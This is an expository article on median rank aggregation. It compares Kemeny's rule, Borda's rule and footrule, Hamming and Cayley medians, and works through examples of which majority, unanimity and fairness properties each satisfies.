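# Median rank aggregation and Kemeny's rule: which fairness and majority properties consensus rankings satisfy

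## Rankings, distances and the median of a profile

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one. Elections are a familiar case, in which each voter ranks the candidates and the group needs a single ranking. The rankings need not come from voters. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) uses as its running example a booking website that lets users sort hotels by price, review score and location at once. Biologists and designers of recommender systems also need to merge ranked lists.

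Systematic study of rank aggregation began in eighteenth-century France. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, trace two traditions to two members of the Académie Royale des Sciences. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770 that a candidate earn 0 points for each last place on a ballot, 1 for each next-to-last place and so on, with the highest total winning. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed that a candidate who defeats every other in one-to-one majority votes should win. John Kemeny (1959), in *Mathematics without Numbers*, took a geometric approach, measuring how far apart two rankings are and looking for a ranking as close as possible to all the ballots. A ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots is a median ranking, and its properties depend heavily on the distance used.

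### Ballots, majority margins and Condorcet's cycle

A ranking is a strict order of all the candidates from best to worst, so abc means the ranking with a first, b second and c third. There are 6 possible rankings of three candidates, 24 of four, and more than 3.6 million of ten. A profile is the collection of rankings, or ballots, that the group wants to combine. Lederer and colleagues give each ballot in a profile a weight, with the weights summing to one. This covers elections, where a ballot's weight is the share of voters who cast it, and the hotel case, where "price" might be a ballot with weight 60%.

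Much of the theory depends only on the pairwise counts of a profile, which are, for each pair x and y, the number of voters who place x above y and the number who place y above x. The majority margin of x over y is the first number minus the second. If four voters prefer x and three prefer y, the margin is +1.

Deciding each pair of candidates by majority does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three voters submit the rankings abc, bca and cab. Two of them (abc and cab) place a above b, two (abc and bca) place b above c, and two (bca and cab) place c above a. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders* (Mirkin and Fenner, 2016) describes this pattern, known as Condorcet's cycle, as a basis of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Any rule that returns a ranking here must overrule at least one majority, so it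 needs a further principle for choosing which, such as minimising a distance.

### Five ways to measure distance

Write r(x) for the position of candidate x in ranking r, with 1 for the top. The distances that matter most for rank aggregation are these:

- Kendall tau: the number of pairs {x, y} with (r(x) − r(y)) · (s(x) − s(y)) < 0, that is, the pairs that r and s order differently.
- Spearman's footrule: Σ |r(x) − s(x)|, the sum over all candidates of the difference between their positions.
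- Squared Spearman: Σ (r(x) − s(x))², the same sum with each difference squared.
- Hamming: the number of candidates with r(x) ≠ s(x), which is also the number of positions that the two rankings fill differently.
- Cayley: the fewest exchanges of two candidates that turn r into s, whether or not the two stand next to each other.

The Kendall tau distance is also the fewest exchanges of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other, so it is also called the swap distance or bubble-sort distance. nLab's *Cayley distance* uses this description to contrast it with the Cayley distance. Maurice Kendall published his measure in 1938, but Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use back to Cramer in 1750.

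Cayley's distance also has a closed formula, the number of candidates minus the number of cycles in the permutation that turns one ranking into the other. Going from abcd to dbca swaps a and d and leaves b and c in place. The permutation has three cycles, (a d), (b) and (c), so the distance is 4 − 3 = 1.

The squared Spearman measure is not a true distance because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the measure is 2 from abc to bac and 2 from bac to bca, but 6 from abc to bca. Its square root is a proper distance. The squared form is still loosely called a distance here because its median leads to Borda's rule.

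The differences between the five are easiest to see from a fixed starting point, so the table gives the distance from abcd to five other rankings.

| Ranking | Kendall tau | Footrule | Squared Spearman | Hamming | Cayley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bacd | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| badc | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| bcda | 3 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| dbca | 5 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| dcba | 6 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

Under Cayley's distance, the complete reversal dcba is as close to abcd as badc is, though badc only swaps two pairs of neighbours. Under both Cayley's and Hamming distance, exchanging the best candidate with the worst (dbca) changes the ranking by the same amount as exchanging the top two. Both distances ignore the order of the positions, so rearranging the positions in the same way in both rankings changes neither distance. This is a serious defect for preferences, since second place is closer to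 first than last place is. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) therefore recommends the footrule, Kendall and Spearman distances for preference data. It gives a pair of rankings for which Cayley's distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is only 0.25, while the other three lie between 2/3 and 0.8. Exchanging the first and last of five candidates produces exactly those figures.

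### How Kemeny arrived at his distance

Kemeny allowed rankings to contain ties. He listed conditions that a reasonable distance between rankings should meet and showed that only one function meets them. Can and Storcken present these as five conditions.

The metric condition requires that distances are never negative, are zero only between identical rankings, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality. Betweenness requires that if a ranking s lies between r and t, the distance from r to t is the distance from r to s plus the distance from s to t. For rankings without ties, s lies between r and t when it keeps the order of every pair on which r and t agree. Neutrality requires that renaming the candidates changes no distance. Reducibility requires that if two rankings have the same candidates in the same order at the top, or at the bottom, deleting those candidates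 leaves the distance unchanged. Normalisation sets the smallest positive distance to 1.

Can and Storcken proved that reducibility is redundant, because the other four conditions already imply it. For strict rankings, the argument starts with neutrality, which implies that swapping the candidates in positions k and k + 1 always moves a ranking the same distance, c(k), whoever the candidates are. Suppose three neighbours in the order xyz, starting at position k, are reversed to zyx. One route goes through yxz and yzx and has length c(k) + c(k+1) + c(k). The other goes through xzy and zxy and has length c(k+1) + c(k) + c(k+1). Every ranking on either route lies between the two ends, so by betweenness both sums equal the distance between the ends, and hence c(k) = c(k+1). All swaps of neighbours therefore have the same length. Since a shortest path between two rankings reverses each disputed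 pair exactly once, the distance is a constant times the number of disputed pairs, which is Kendall tau up to scale.

The other four conditions are all needed. For example, a function that assigns distance 1 to every pair of different rankings satisfies every condition except betweenness, and one that counts disagreements involving one chosen candidate twice violates only neutrality.

Kemeny's distance between two rankings without ties is twice their Kendall tau distance. This is because his framework allows ties, and a tie between x and y lies halfway between "x above y" and "y above x". Making or breaking a tie is the smallest change and is normalised to a distance of 1, so reversing a pair adds 2. Doubling every distance does not change which rankings are closest to the profile.

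The derivation depends mainly on betweenness, and this is the condition a critic would attack. The ranking bac lies between abc and cba, so betweenness requires its distances from the two to add up to the distance between them. Under the footrule, bac is 2 from abc and 4 from cba, but abc and cba are only 4 apart. The footrule therefore violates betweenness, as do the Hamming and Cayley distances. Someone who thinks a ranking is essentially a set of pairwise comparisons will count this against the footrule, but someone who thinks it is essentially an assignment of positions has no particular reason to accept the axiom, so the uniqueness theorem settles little for them.

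### Medians, means and ties

A distance between two rankings does not yet say how to combine many. Kemeny took two candidates from statistics. For a chosen distance d and ballots s₁, …, sₙ, a median ranking is a ranking r that minimises

d(r, s₁) + d(r, s₂) + … + d(r, sₙ).

A mean ranking minimises the sum of the squared distances, d(r, s₁)² + … + d(r, sₙ)². The names come from ordinary numbers, where the median minimises the sum of absolute differences and the mean minimises the sum of squared differences. In *Deepest voting on rankings*, Aubin, Rolland and colleagues (2026) call the median the "consensus ranking" and the mean the "barycenter ranking". Below, "mean ranking" refers to the Kendall tau distance unless stated otherwise. Under this distance, Kemeny's rule returns the median rankings, and the rule that Lederer and colleagues named the Squared Kemeny rule returns the mean rankings.

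According to Young and Levenglick, Kemeny left open whether to prefer the median or the mean. The choice can change the consensus, as when three voters submit abc and two submit cba. The median is abc, the majority's ranking, with a total distance of 2 × 3 = 6. Its sum of squared distances is 2 × 9 = 18, whereas bac and acb, each one swap from abc and two from cba, both score 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. These two rankings therefore tie as the mean, and both are closer to the minority's ranking than the median is.

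A median always exists because there are finitely many rankings, but Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) point out in *Beyond Kemeny Medians* that it need not be unique. In Condorcet's cycle, each of the three ballots has a Kendall total of 4 and each of the other three rankings has a total of 5, so Kemeny's rule returns the set {abc, bca, cab}. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, Phung and Hamel (2025) give a profile of four ballots over eight candidates with eight medians, all with a total of 35. Tied medians are common enough that a rule formally assigns a non-empty set of rankings to each profile. Usually the set has one member. When it has more, a group that needs a single ranking must add its own tie-breaking procedure.

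When ballots have no ties, allowing ties in the output cannot lower the minimum total Kemeny distance. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) give the reason in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*. If a median contains a group of tied candidates, replacing the tie with some order or with its reverse changes the total distance by equal and opposite amounts, so at least one of the two orders does as well as the tie. Hence some median has no ties. Even when only 51 of 100 voters prefer a to b, the median places a ahead of b.

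### A worked example

Seven voters rank three candidates. Two submit abc, three submit bac, and two submit cab. This profile, Example 1, will serve several times. The pairwise counts are:

- a over b: 4 to 3
- a over c: 5 to 2
- b over c: 5 to 2

The Kendall total of a ranking can be found from these counts by adding up, over all pairs, the number of voters who prefer the opposite order to the ranking's.

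| Ranking | Voters against its order of a and b | … of a and c | … of b and c | Kendall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| bac | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| acb | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| bca | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| cab | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| cba | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The median is abc. Measuring ballot by ballot gives the same answer, since abc is at distance 0 from the two abc ballots, 1 from the three bac ballots and 2 from the two cab ballots, for a total of 7. The most common ballot, bac, comes second, and the median ranks b below a even though b has more first places. The result depends on a single voter's preference between a and b. It also depends on the choice of distance, and the footrule picks bac from the same ballots.

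The total of 7 is the lowest possible, because on each pair any ranking disagrees with at least as many voters as the minority contains, and the minorities here number 3, 2 and 2. Some ranking reaches this lower bound exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In Condorcet's cycle the minorities add up to 3, but the best rankings have a total of 4 because each must overrule one majority.

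### A median ranking is not an ordering by median position

Finding a median ranking is different from sorting the candidates by their median positions across the ballots. Aubin and colleagues identify the candidate with the lowest median position as the winner under Bucklin's rule. In Example 1, candidate a occupies positions 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and candidate b positions 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, so both have median position 2, while c has 3. Sorting by median position therefore ties a and b, whereas the Kendall median separates them.

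The two methods can also choose different winners. With the five ballots abcd, abdc, cdab, cbad and dbac, a beats b, c and d, b beats c and d, and c beats d, each by 3 to 2, so the only Kendall median is abcd. But a is third on three ballots, which gives it a median position of 3, the same as c and d. Candidate b is second on four ballots, so its median position is 2 and Bucklin's rule elects it.

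Aubin and colleagues prove that Bucklin's rule coincides with neither the median nor the mean rule even under the footrule, which compares positions. The obstacle is that median positions need not form a ranking, as (2, 2, 3) in Example 1 illustrates. If they happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, one for each candidate, then sorting by them produces a footrule median, because no candidate's sum of position differences could be smaller. Otherwise some candidate has to be moved from its median position, and sorting by medians doesn't account for how much this adds to the footrule distance. *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation* (2026) takes medians position by position over three rankings and then needs a second step to remove duplicates and restore a valid ranking.

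### Properties on which to judge a rule

Social-choice theory, the study of collective decision rules, compares rules by general properties whose definitions do not require a distance. The table lists the properties that matter for median rankings. Whether a median rule has a given property depends entirely on the distance in some cases and not at all in others.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
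| Anonymity | The outcome does not depend on which voter cast which ballot. |
| Neutrality | Renaming the candidates renames them in the outcome and changes nothing else. |
| Pareto dominance | If every voter places x above y, so does the outcome. |
| Majority-ballot property | A ranking that more than half of the voters submit is the outcome. |
| Condorcet criterion | A candidate who beats every other in pairwise majority votes (a Condorcet winner) comes first. |
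| Majority principle | If the pairwise majority verdicts form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. |
| Extended Condorcet criterion | If every member of one group of candidates beats every member of the rest by a majority, the whole group stands above the rest. |
| Reinforcement | If two separate electorates share some outcomes, the merged electorate returns exactly the shared ones. |
| Strategyproofness | No voter can get an outcome closer to her true ranking by reporting a different one. |

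Young and Levenglick call reinforcement "consistency" and explain it with two committees. If the committees meet separately and reach the same ranking, a joint meeting should not reach a different one. The property applies only when the whole rankings match. If both committees rank a first but disagree about the order of b and c, reinforcement places no constraint on the joint ranking, so it doesn't even require that a stay first.

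## What every median rule guarantees, and what depends on the distance

Kemeny's rule, the footrule and Borda's method use different distances, but each chooses a ranking r that minimises T(r), the sum of the distances from r to the n ballots. Several properties follow from this shared form, whatever the distance.

### Treating voters and candidates alike

Every median rule is anonymous, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If two voters trade ballots, the total distance T(r) stays the same for every r, and so do the rankings that minimise it. The same argument holds if each distance is squared before adding.

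Neutrality requires only that renaming the candidates in the same way in two rankings leaves the distance between them unchanged. If we then rename the candidates on every ballot, the renamed version of any ranking r is as far from each new ballot as r was from the old one, so the new medians are the old medians renamed. All five distances in the previous section meet this condition because their formulas use positions and pairs without regard to which candidates occupy them.

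Neutrality needs more care when the distance is weighted. Aubin and colleagues state that every rule of this type is neutral, but their proof assumes the condition. They also suggest two kinds of weight, one based on the positions at which two rankings differ and the other on how similar the candidates are. Position weights preserve neutrality because they treat all candidates alike, even if a disagreement about first place counts more than one about last place. When Aubin and colleagues put all the weight of the Hamming distance on first place, the median rule becomes plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places.

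Weights attached to particular candidates break neutrality. Suppose the Kendall tau distance counts every disagreement that involves candidate a twice. For Condorcet's cycle (abc, bca, cab), the ballot cab has a total distance of 6 from the three ballots and each of the other two has 7, so cab is the only median. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns the three ballots into one another, so the profile is the same and the median is still cab, but neutrality requires the renamed ranking, abc. Weights on pairs matter only when the majorities form a cycle. Without one, the majority ranking has the lowest weighted disagreement on every pair, whatever the weights.

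### When the group needs exactly one ranking

Both proofs concern the whole set of medians. If a rule must always return a single ranking, anonymity and neutrality can conflict. Suppose two voters submit ab and ba. If they trade ballots, anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same. But trading ballots here has the same effect as renaming a as b and b as a, so neutrality requires the outcome to reverse. A single ranking cannot meet both requirements, because it always differs from its reversal.

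Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) show in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* that, for n voters and m candidates, an anonymous and neutral rule with a single output exists if and only if every prime factor of n is greater than m. Therefore, no such rule exists when n is even.

To see why, suppose a prime p no greater than m divides n. Split the voters into p equal groups, and give each group a different one of the p rankings obtained by rotating the first p candidates of a single ranking. Condorcet's cycle is the case p = 3. Renaming each rotated candidate as the next in the cycle only changes which voters hold which ballots. The outcome would therefore have to stay the same under this renaming, but the renaming changes every ranking.

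In the other direction, suppose some renaming that changes at least one name turns a profile into itself. Repeating it enough times gives a renaming that returns to the start after a prime number p of steps, with p at most m. The ballots then fall into groups of p different rankings, all equally common within a group, so p divides n. If no prime up to m divides n, no profile has this symmetry. A rule can then pick any ranking for one profile and extend the choice by renaming, without assigning two different rankings to the same profile.

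With three or four candidates, a third of all electorate sizes qualify (1, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on), and with ten candidates fewer than a quarter do. For other sizes, a group that insists on one ranking has to give up at least one desirable property. Letting the chair's ballot break ties violates anonymity, and breaking them alphabetically violates neutrality. Drawing lots favours nobody in advance, but the ballots alone no longer determine the outcome.

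When the number of voters is suitable, the ballots can break the tie. Suppose five voters submit abc, abc, bca, cab and cba. Each majority in the cycle is 3 to 2, and Kemeny's rule returns abc, bca and cab, each at a total distance of 7 from the ballots. Choosing the most common ballot among them gives abc and treats all voters and all candidates equally.

Allowing ties in the output also eases the conflict, since two voters who submit ab and ba can then get a tie between a and b. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022) prove in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation* that single-output rules of this kind can be anonymous, respect unanimity and satisfy a weakened form of neutrality.

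### Merging two electorates

Every median rule satisfies reinforcement because, when two electorates merge, a ranking's total distance is the sum of its totals in the two. Suppose some ranking has the lowest total in both, m₁ in the first and m₂ in the second. The lowest combined total is then m₁ + m₂, and a ranking reaches it only if it has the lowest total in each electorate. The medians of the merged electorate are therefore exactly the rankings that are medians of both.

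For example, three voters who submit Condorcet's cycle leave Kemeny's rule tied between abc, bca and cab. Two other voters, taken alone, submit abc and acb and leave it tied between those two rankings. All five voters together have the single median abc.

The argument assumes nothing about the distance, not even the triangle inequality, so it also covers squared distances. In *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia state the general result that any rule satisfies reinforcement if each ballot gives a score to every possible ranking and the ranking with the best total wins. They extend the result to rules that break ties by a second score, any remaining ties by a third, and so on.

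Many familiar rules lack reinforcement. Conitzer and colleagues list Bucklin's rule, Copeland's rule (which counts pairwise victories), maximin (which scores each candidate by its worst pairwise result) and ranked pairs (which accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle). Reinforcement is therefore an advantage of minimising a sum of distances, but it gives no reason to prefer one distance over another.

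### A ranking that most voters submit

For the majority-ballot property the distance has to be a true metric, but any metric will do. Suppose k of the n ballots are the same ranking s, and let t be any other ranking. Moving from s to t adds d(s, t) to the distance from each of those k ballots. For each of the other n − k ballots, the triangle inequality implies that the distance falls by at most d(s, t). Hence

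T(t) − T(s) ≥ k · d(s, t) − (n − k) · d(s, t) = (2k − n) · d(s, t).

If k is more than half of n, the right-hand side is positive and s is the only median. If k is exactly half of n, s is a median but may not be the only one, as with the ballots ab and ba. The bound cannot be improved, because equality holds when all the other voters submit t.

Location theory, which studies where to build facilities such as warehouses, has a related result. *A Localization Theorem for Optimal Facility Placement* (Goldman and Witzgall, 1970) shows that a region with at least half of the customer weight must contain a site that minimises the weighted total distance to customers, provided the region meets a further condition.

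Squaring the distances removes the guarantee that a ranking submitted by a majority wins. In the earlier example with three ballots abc and two cba, the mean rankings are bac and acb, although three voters in five submitted abc. Borda's rule also lacks the guarantee, because it minimises the squared Spearman measure, which violates the triangle inequality. If three voters submit abc and two submit bca, the total is 12 for abc and 10 for bac, so Borda's rule chooses bac.

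Under the squared Kendall tau distance, a ranking s is guaranteed to be the only mean if the share α of voters who submit it exceeds 1 − 1/(2D), where D = m(m − 1)/2 is the largest possible distance between rankings of m candidates. In the worst case, everyone else submits the reversal of s. Moving one swap away from s then adds 1 to the squared distance for each voter who submitted s and subtracts D² − (D − 1)² = 2D − 1 for each of the others. The ranking s is therefore the only mean only if α > (1 − α)(2D − 1), which simplifies to α > 1 − 1/(2D). The same threshold is enough against any other ballots, because none reduces the total squared distance by more when the ranking moves away from s. The threshold is 5/6 for three candidates, 11/12 for four and 89/90 for ten.

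Whether the majority-ballot property is desirable depends on what the ballots are. In an election, it is hard to justify rejecting a ranking that most voters submitted. But in the hotel example of Lederer and colleagues, a user who gives price a weight of 60% gets the price ranking alone, and reviews and location have no effect. They make this objection to Kemeny's rule, but by the proof above it applies to the median under every metric. Changing the metric therefore can't give each criterion influence in proportion to its weight. That requires a rule that doesn't minimise a plain sum of distances.

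### Pairs on which every voter agrees

Pareto dominance holds for medians under the Kendall tau and squared Spearman measures, but not under the footrule, Hamming or Cayley distances. Suppose every voter places a above b, but a ranking r has b above a. The natural fix is to swap a and b in r and leave all the other candidates in place.

Suppose every ballot ranks a above b, but r ranks b above a. Under the Kendall tau distance, exchanging a and b in r always brings it closer to every ballot. The exchange removes the disagreement on the pair {a, b}. The only other pairs it affects are those that join a or b to a candidate x standing between them in r. If a ballot ranks x above both or below both, r disagrees with it on exactly one of the pairs {a, x} and {b, x}, both before and after the exchange. If a ballot ranks x between a and b, r disagrees with it on both pairs before the exchange and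 on neither after. The distance from r to each ballot therefore falls by at least 1, so r cannot be a median. The sum of squared distances falls too, so mean rankings also respect every unanimous pair.

The same exchange also works when agreement is nearly unanimous. It increases the distance to a voter who prefers b to a by 1 for that pair and by at most 2 for each candidate in between, for a total of at most 2m − 3. So a stands above b in every Kemeny median once the share of voters who prefer a exceeds 1 − 1/(2m − 2). That threshold is 5/6 for four candidates and 17/18 for ten. With four candidates, a three-quarters majority isn't always enough. If the ballots are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, three of the four voters prefer a to b, yet bcda is one of the medians.

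*Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) uses this kind of exchange for a variant of Kemeny's rule that also compares the favourites within every group of three candidates. It obtains a stricter threshold of 1 − 1/(m² − 3m + 4) for m candidates, which is 7/8 for four candidates and about 98.7% for ten.

For the footrule, suppose r has b at position p and a at a later position q, while a ballot has a at position u and b at a later position v. Swapping a and b in r reduces its distance to that ballot by twice the length of the overlap between the intervals [p, q] and [u, v]. The swap therefore never increases the distance, but it leaves the distance unchanged if the intervals don't overlap. Under the squared Spearman measure, the swap reduces the distance by 2(q − p)(v − u), which is positive, so Borda's rule always respects unanimous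 pairs.

Two ballots, abcd and cdab, show the difference. Both place a above b and c above d. The table gives the total distance of each of three rankings from the two ballots.

| Ranking | Kendall tau | Footrule | Squared Spearman | Hamming | Cayley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| cabd | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| cbad | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Lowest possible total | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

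Both voters rank a above b, but the ranking cbad, which places b above a, is a median under the footrule, Hamming and Cayley distances. Exchanging a and b gives cabd, which has the same total distance to the votes under the footrule but a larger total distance under Hamming and Cayley.

When a rule can return several rankings, "the outcome respects unanimity" can mean two things. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) separates them for judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. Weak unanimity requires at least one output to respect what all members accept, and strong unanimity requires every output to do so.

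The footrule satisfies weak unanimity, because a footrule median with the smallest Kendall total among all footrule medians respects every unanimous pair. If it reversed one, exchanging the two candidates would lower its Kendall total without raising its footrule total, so it would not have had the smallest Kendall total.

It also follows that a group using the footrule can satisfy Pareto dominance in full by using the Kendall total to break ties. The combined rule remains anonymous and neutral, and it still satisfies reinforcement by the result of Conitzer and colleagues on successive tie-breaking.

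### Where Hamming and Cayley fail outright

Under the Hamming distance, the only median can reverse a preference that every voter shares, so tie-breaking cannot prevent the reversal. Suppose three voters submit abcdef, cdabef and cefdab, all of which place a directly above b. A ranking minimises the Hamming total by matching as many ballot positions as possible. Two voters put c first, two put d fourth, two put e fifth and two put f sixth, so those candidates take those places. That leaves second and third for a and b. One voter has b second and one has a third, but nobody has a second or b third. The unique median is therefore cbadef, with a total of 8. The best ranking that keeps a above b has a total of 9.

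Cayley's distance has the same unique median, cbadef, on these ballots. The distances between the three ballots are 2, 4 and 4, so by the triangle inequality any ranking's total distance to the ballots is at least half their sum, which is 5. The ranking cbadef reaches this minimum, at distances 1, 1 and 3. Any other ranking with a total of 5 must also be one exchange from each of the first two ballots. The only other such ranking is adcbef, which is 5 exchanges from the third ballot. Kemeny's rule returns cdabef, which agrees with the majority on every pair and keeps a above b.

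Aubin and colleagues use "unanimity" for the weaker property that a candidate who is first on every ballot must be first in the outcome. They prove it for the Hamming, Kendall tau, footrule and Spearman distances, whether or not one squares the distances before adding them. The property can fail through a tie when the distance is the largest displacement of any single candidate. In their example, five voters put the same candidate first, but one of the three medians has a different candidate first.

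Aubin and colleagues leave the question open for Cayley's distance, but a short argument shows that the property holds. Suppose a is first on every ballot and r has b first. Exchanging a and b in r puts a in the position it has on every ballot, so each ballot can now be reached with exactly one fewer exchange. The distance to every ballot therefore falls by 1, and r is not a median.

The same reasoning applies to any position on which all voters agree. If everyone places x second, every Hamming median and every Cayley median places x second. Kemeny's rule does not guarantee this. With the ballots axbc, bxca and cxab, every voter places x second, but x beats each of the other candidates by two votes to one. The Kemeny medians are xabc, xbca and xcab, each with a total distance of 7, and all of them place x first. The smallest total distance for a ranking with x second is 8.

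These distances can therefore treat unanimity about a comparison differently from unanimity about a position. One defence of the Hamming distance is that it never overrides unanimous agreement about who belongs in which place, which matters if the ranking assigns people to distinct posts. This defence is weak when the rankings express preferences. A voter who ranks a fifth and b sixth has clearly stated that a is better, yet cbadef puts b above a even though every voter ranks a above b.

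## The case for pairwise majorities: Kemeny's rule

With two candidates, most people accept that the group should rank first the one more voters prefer. Supporters of Kemeny's rule want to extend this to any number of candidates. Truchon (2004) holds in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating* that the final order of two competitors should reflect the majority's opinion whenever this is possible without contradiction. Condorcet's cycle shows that it isn't always possible. Kemeny's rule then chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with voters, summed over all pairs of candidates. Its supporters therefore see the Kendall tau median as the closest thing to majority rule that always produces a ranking.

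Kemeny's median always puts a Condorcet winner first. Kemeny didn't mention this property, but Young and Levenglick consider it an excellent reason to prefer the median to the mean. In the earlier example with three ballots abc and two cba, a beats both b and c, yet one of the two tied mean rankings puts b first.

### Adding up the overturned majorities

On each pair of candidates, a ranking that sides with the majority overrules the minority. A ranking that sides with the minority overrules the majority, which equals the minority plus the majority margin. The total Kendall tau distance of a ranking r is therefore

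T(r) = (sum of the minorities on all pairs) + (sum of the margins of the majorities that r overturns).

The first sum is the same for every ranking, so the Kemeny medians are exactly the rankings with the smallest second sum. A tied pair has a margin of zero, so it doesn't affect the choice.

In Example 1 the minorities add up to 7. The ranking bac overturns only the 4-to-3 majority for a over b, which adds 1 and gives the total of 8 found earlier. The ranking cba overturns all three majorities, whose margins are 1, 3 and 3, for a total of 14.

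The same problem can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from the winner of each pairwise vote to the loser, weighted by the margin. Akbari and Escobedo, in *Lower Bounds on Kemeny Rank Aggregation with Non-Strict Rankings*, describe Kemeny's problem as deleting arrows with the smallest possible total weight until no cycle remains. Any ranking that follows the remaining arrows is a Kemeny median.

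Kemeny's rule therefore uses only the pairwise margins from the ballots. Removing two voters with exactly opposite rankings leaves the outcome unchanged. Young and Levenglick use a similar pair of ballots in their proofs. The ballots xyabc and cbaxy both rank x above y but cancel on every other pair, so together they add 2 to the margin of x over y and leave the other margins unchanged. Combining such pairs can produce any pattern of pairwise majorities, including cycles of any length.

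### Neighbours in a Kemeny ranking

The majority properties of Kemeny's rule all follow from one fact, proved by Young and Levenglick and also by Truchon. If x stands directly above y in a Kemeny ranking, no majority prefers y to x. Because x and y are neighbours, exchanging them leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the change in total distance depends only on the voters' preferences between x and y. If more voters preferred y to x, the exchange would lower the total, and the original ranking would not be a median. If the vote on the two is tied, the exchange produces another median.

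Each candidate in a Kemeny ranking therefore beats or ties the one directly below it.

**The majority principle.** If the pairwise majorities form a ranking with no ties, the Kemeny ranking is that ranking. Each candidate in a Kemeny ranking beats the next and, because the majorities contain no cycle, also beats everyone further down.

**The Condorcet criterion.** In a Kemeny ranking, no candidate stands directly above a candidate that a majority prefers to it. So if a majority prefers x to each other candidate, nobody can stand directly above x, and x comes first in every Kemeny ranking.

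**The Condorcet loser.** Suppose x loses to every other candidate. By the same reasoning, nobody can stand directly below x, so x comes last.

**The extended Condorcet criterion.** Suppose every member of a group G beats every candidate outside it. If an outsider ranked above a member of G, then going down the ranking from that outsider to that member, we would find an outsider directly above a member. A majority prefers that member to the outsider directly above it, which is again impossible. So every member of G ranks above every outsider.

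**The Smith set** is the smallest non-empty group of candidates who all beat every outsider. When there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that candidate. There is always exactly one Smith set because, of any two groups whose members all beat every outsider, one must contain the other. Otherwise each group would have a member that the other lacked, and those two candidates would have to beat each other, which is impossible. By the extended criterion, the Smith set fills the top places of every Kemeny ranking. John Smith proposed the property in 1973.

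Borda's rule lacks several of these properties. In the earlier example with three abc ballots and two bca ballots, it puts b first although a beats both b and c by pairwise majority.

Truchon states the extended criterion for a sequence of groups in which every candidate beats every candidate in the later groups. He also proves that ranking each group separately by Kemeny's rule, and placing the results one after another, gives a Kemeny ranking of all the candidates. Every ranking that keeps the groups in order has the same number of disagreements with the voters over pairs from different groups, so only the order within each group remains to be chosen.

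The extended criterion is also useful for combining results from several search engines. Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Approximate Condorcet Partitioning*, credit Dwork and colleagues (2001) with showing that such properties help detect spam. If a spam page fools a few engines but most engines place every genuine page above it, the spam page comes last in the Kemeny ranking.

These properties do not single out Kemeny's rule. Truchon proves that Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories, also satisfies the extended criterion. The two rules can still disagree sharply within a cycle. In one of Truchon's examples, where a cycle covers all six skaters, Copeland's rule puts A first, B and C tied for second, D and E tied for fourth, and F last, while the only Kemeny ranking is EABCDF. Both results are compatible with the majority properties, so choosing between such rules requires other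 grounds, such as reinforcement, which Copeland's rule lacks, or the uniqueness theorems in the next section.

### Majorities that Kemeny's rule overturns

The exchange argument applies only to neighbours. When other candidates stand between x and y, swapping x and y also changes the order of other pairs, so a median can rank x above y even though a majority prefers y. In Condorcet's cycle, the median abc places a above c although two of the three voters prefer c to a. Its neighbouring pairs do follow the majority, since a beats b and b beats c.

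The overturned majority can be very large. Suppose ten voters rank x, y and eight other candidates, and every voter places those eight in the same order. Let K be the list of these eight in that order.

- Four voters submit K, x, y.
- Four voters submit x, y, K.
- Two voters submit y, K, x.

Eight of the ten voters prefer x to y. But y beats each of the eight others in K by 6 to 4, and each of them beats x by 6 to 4. The ranking y, K, x overturns only the majority for x over y, whose margin is 6. Any ranking with x above y overturns at least one majority with a margin of 2 for each of the eight others, so the margins it overturns total at least 16. The only Kemeny median is therefore y, K, x, which puts y first and x last.

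A critic can reasonably object that this overturns the largest of the disputed majorities. Ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest, would keep x above y. A supporter of Kemeny's rule can reply that keeping this majority means overturning at least eight others. The properties derived above do not settle whether several small majorities can together outweigh a large one.

Kemeny's rule can overturn pairwise majorities only up to a certain size. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* proves that, for m candidates, the previous section's threshold of 1 − 1/(2m − 2) can be lowered to 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four candidates and 90% for ten.

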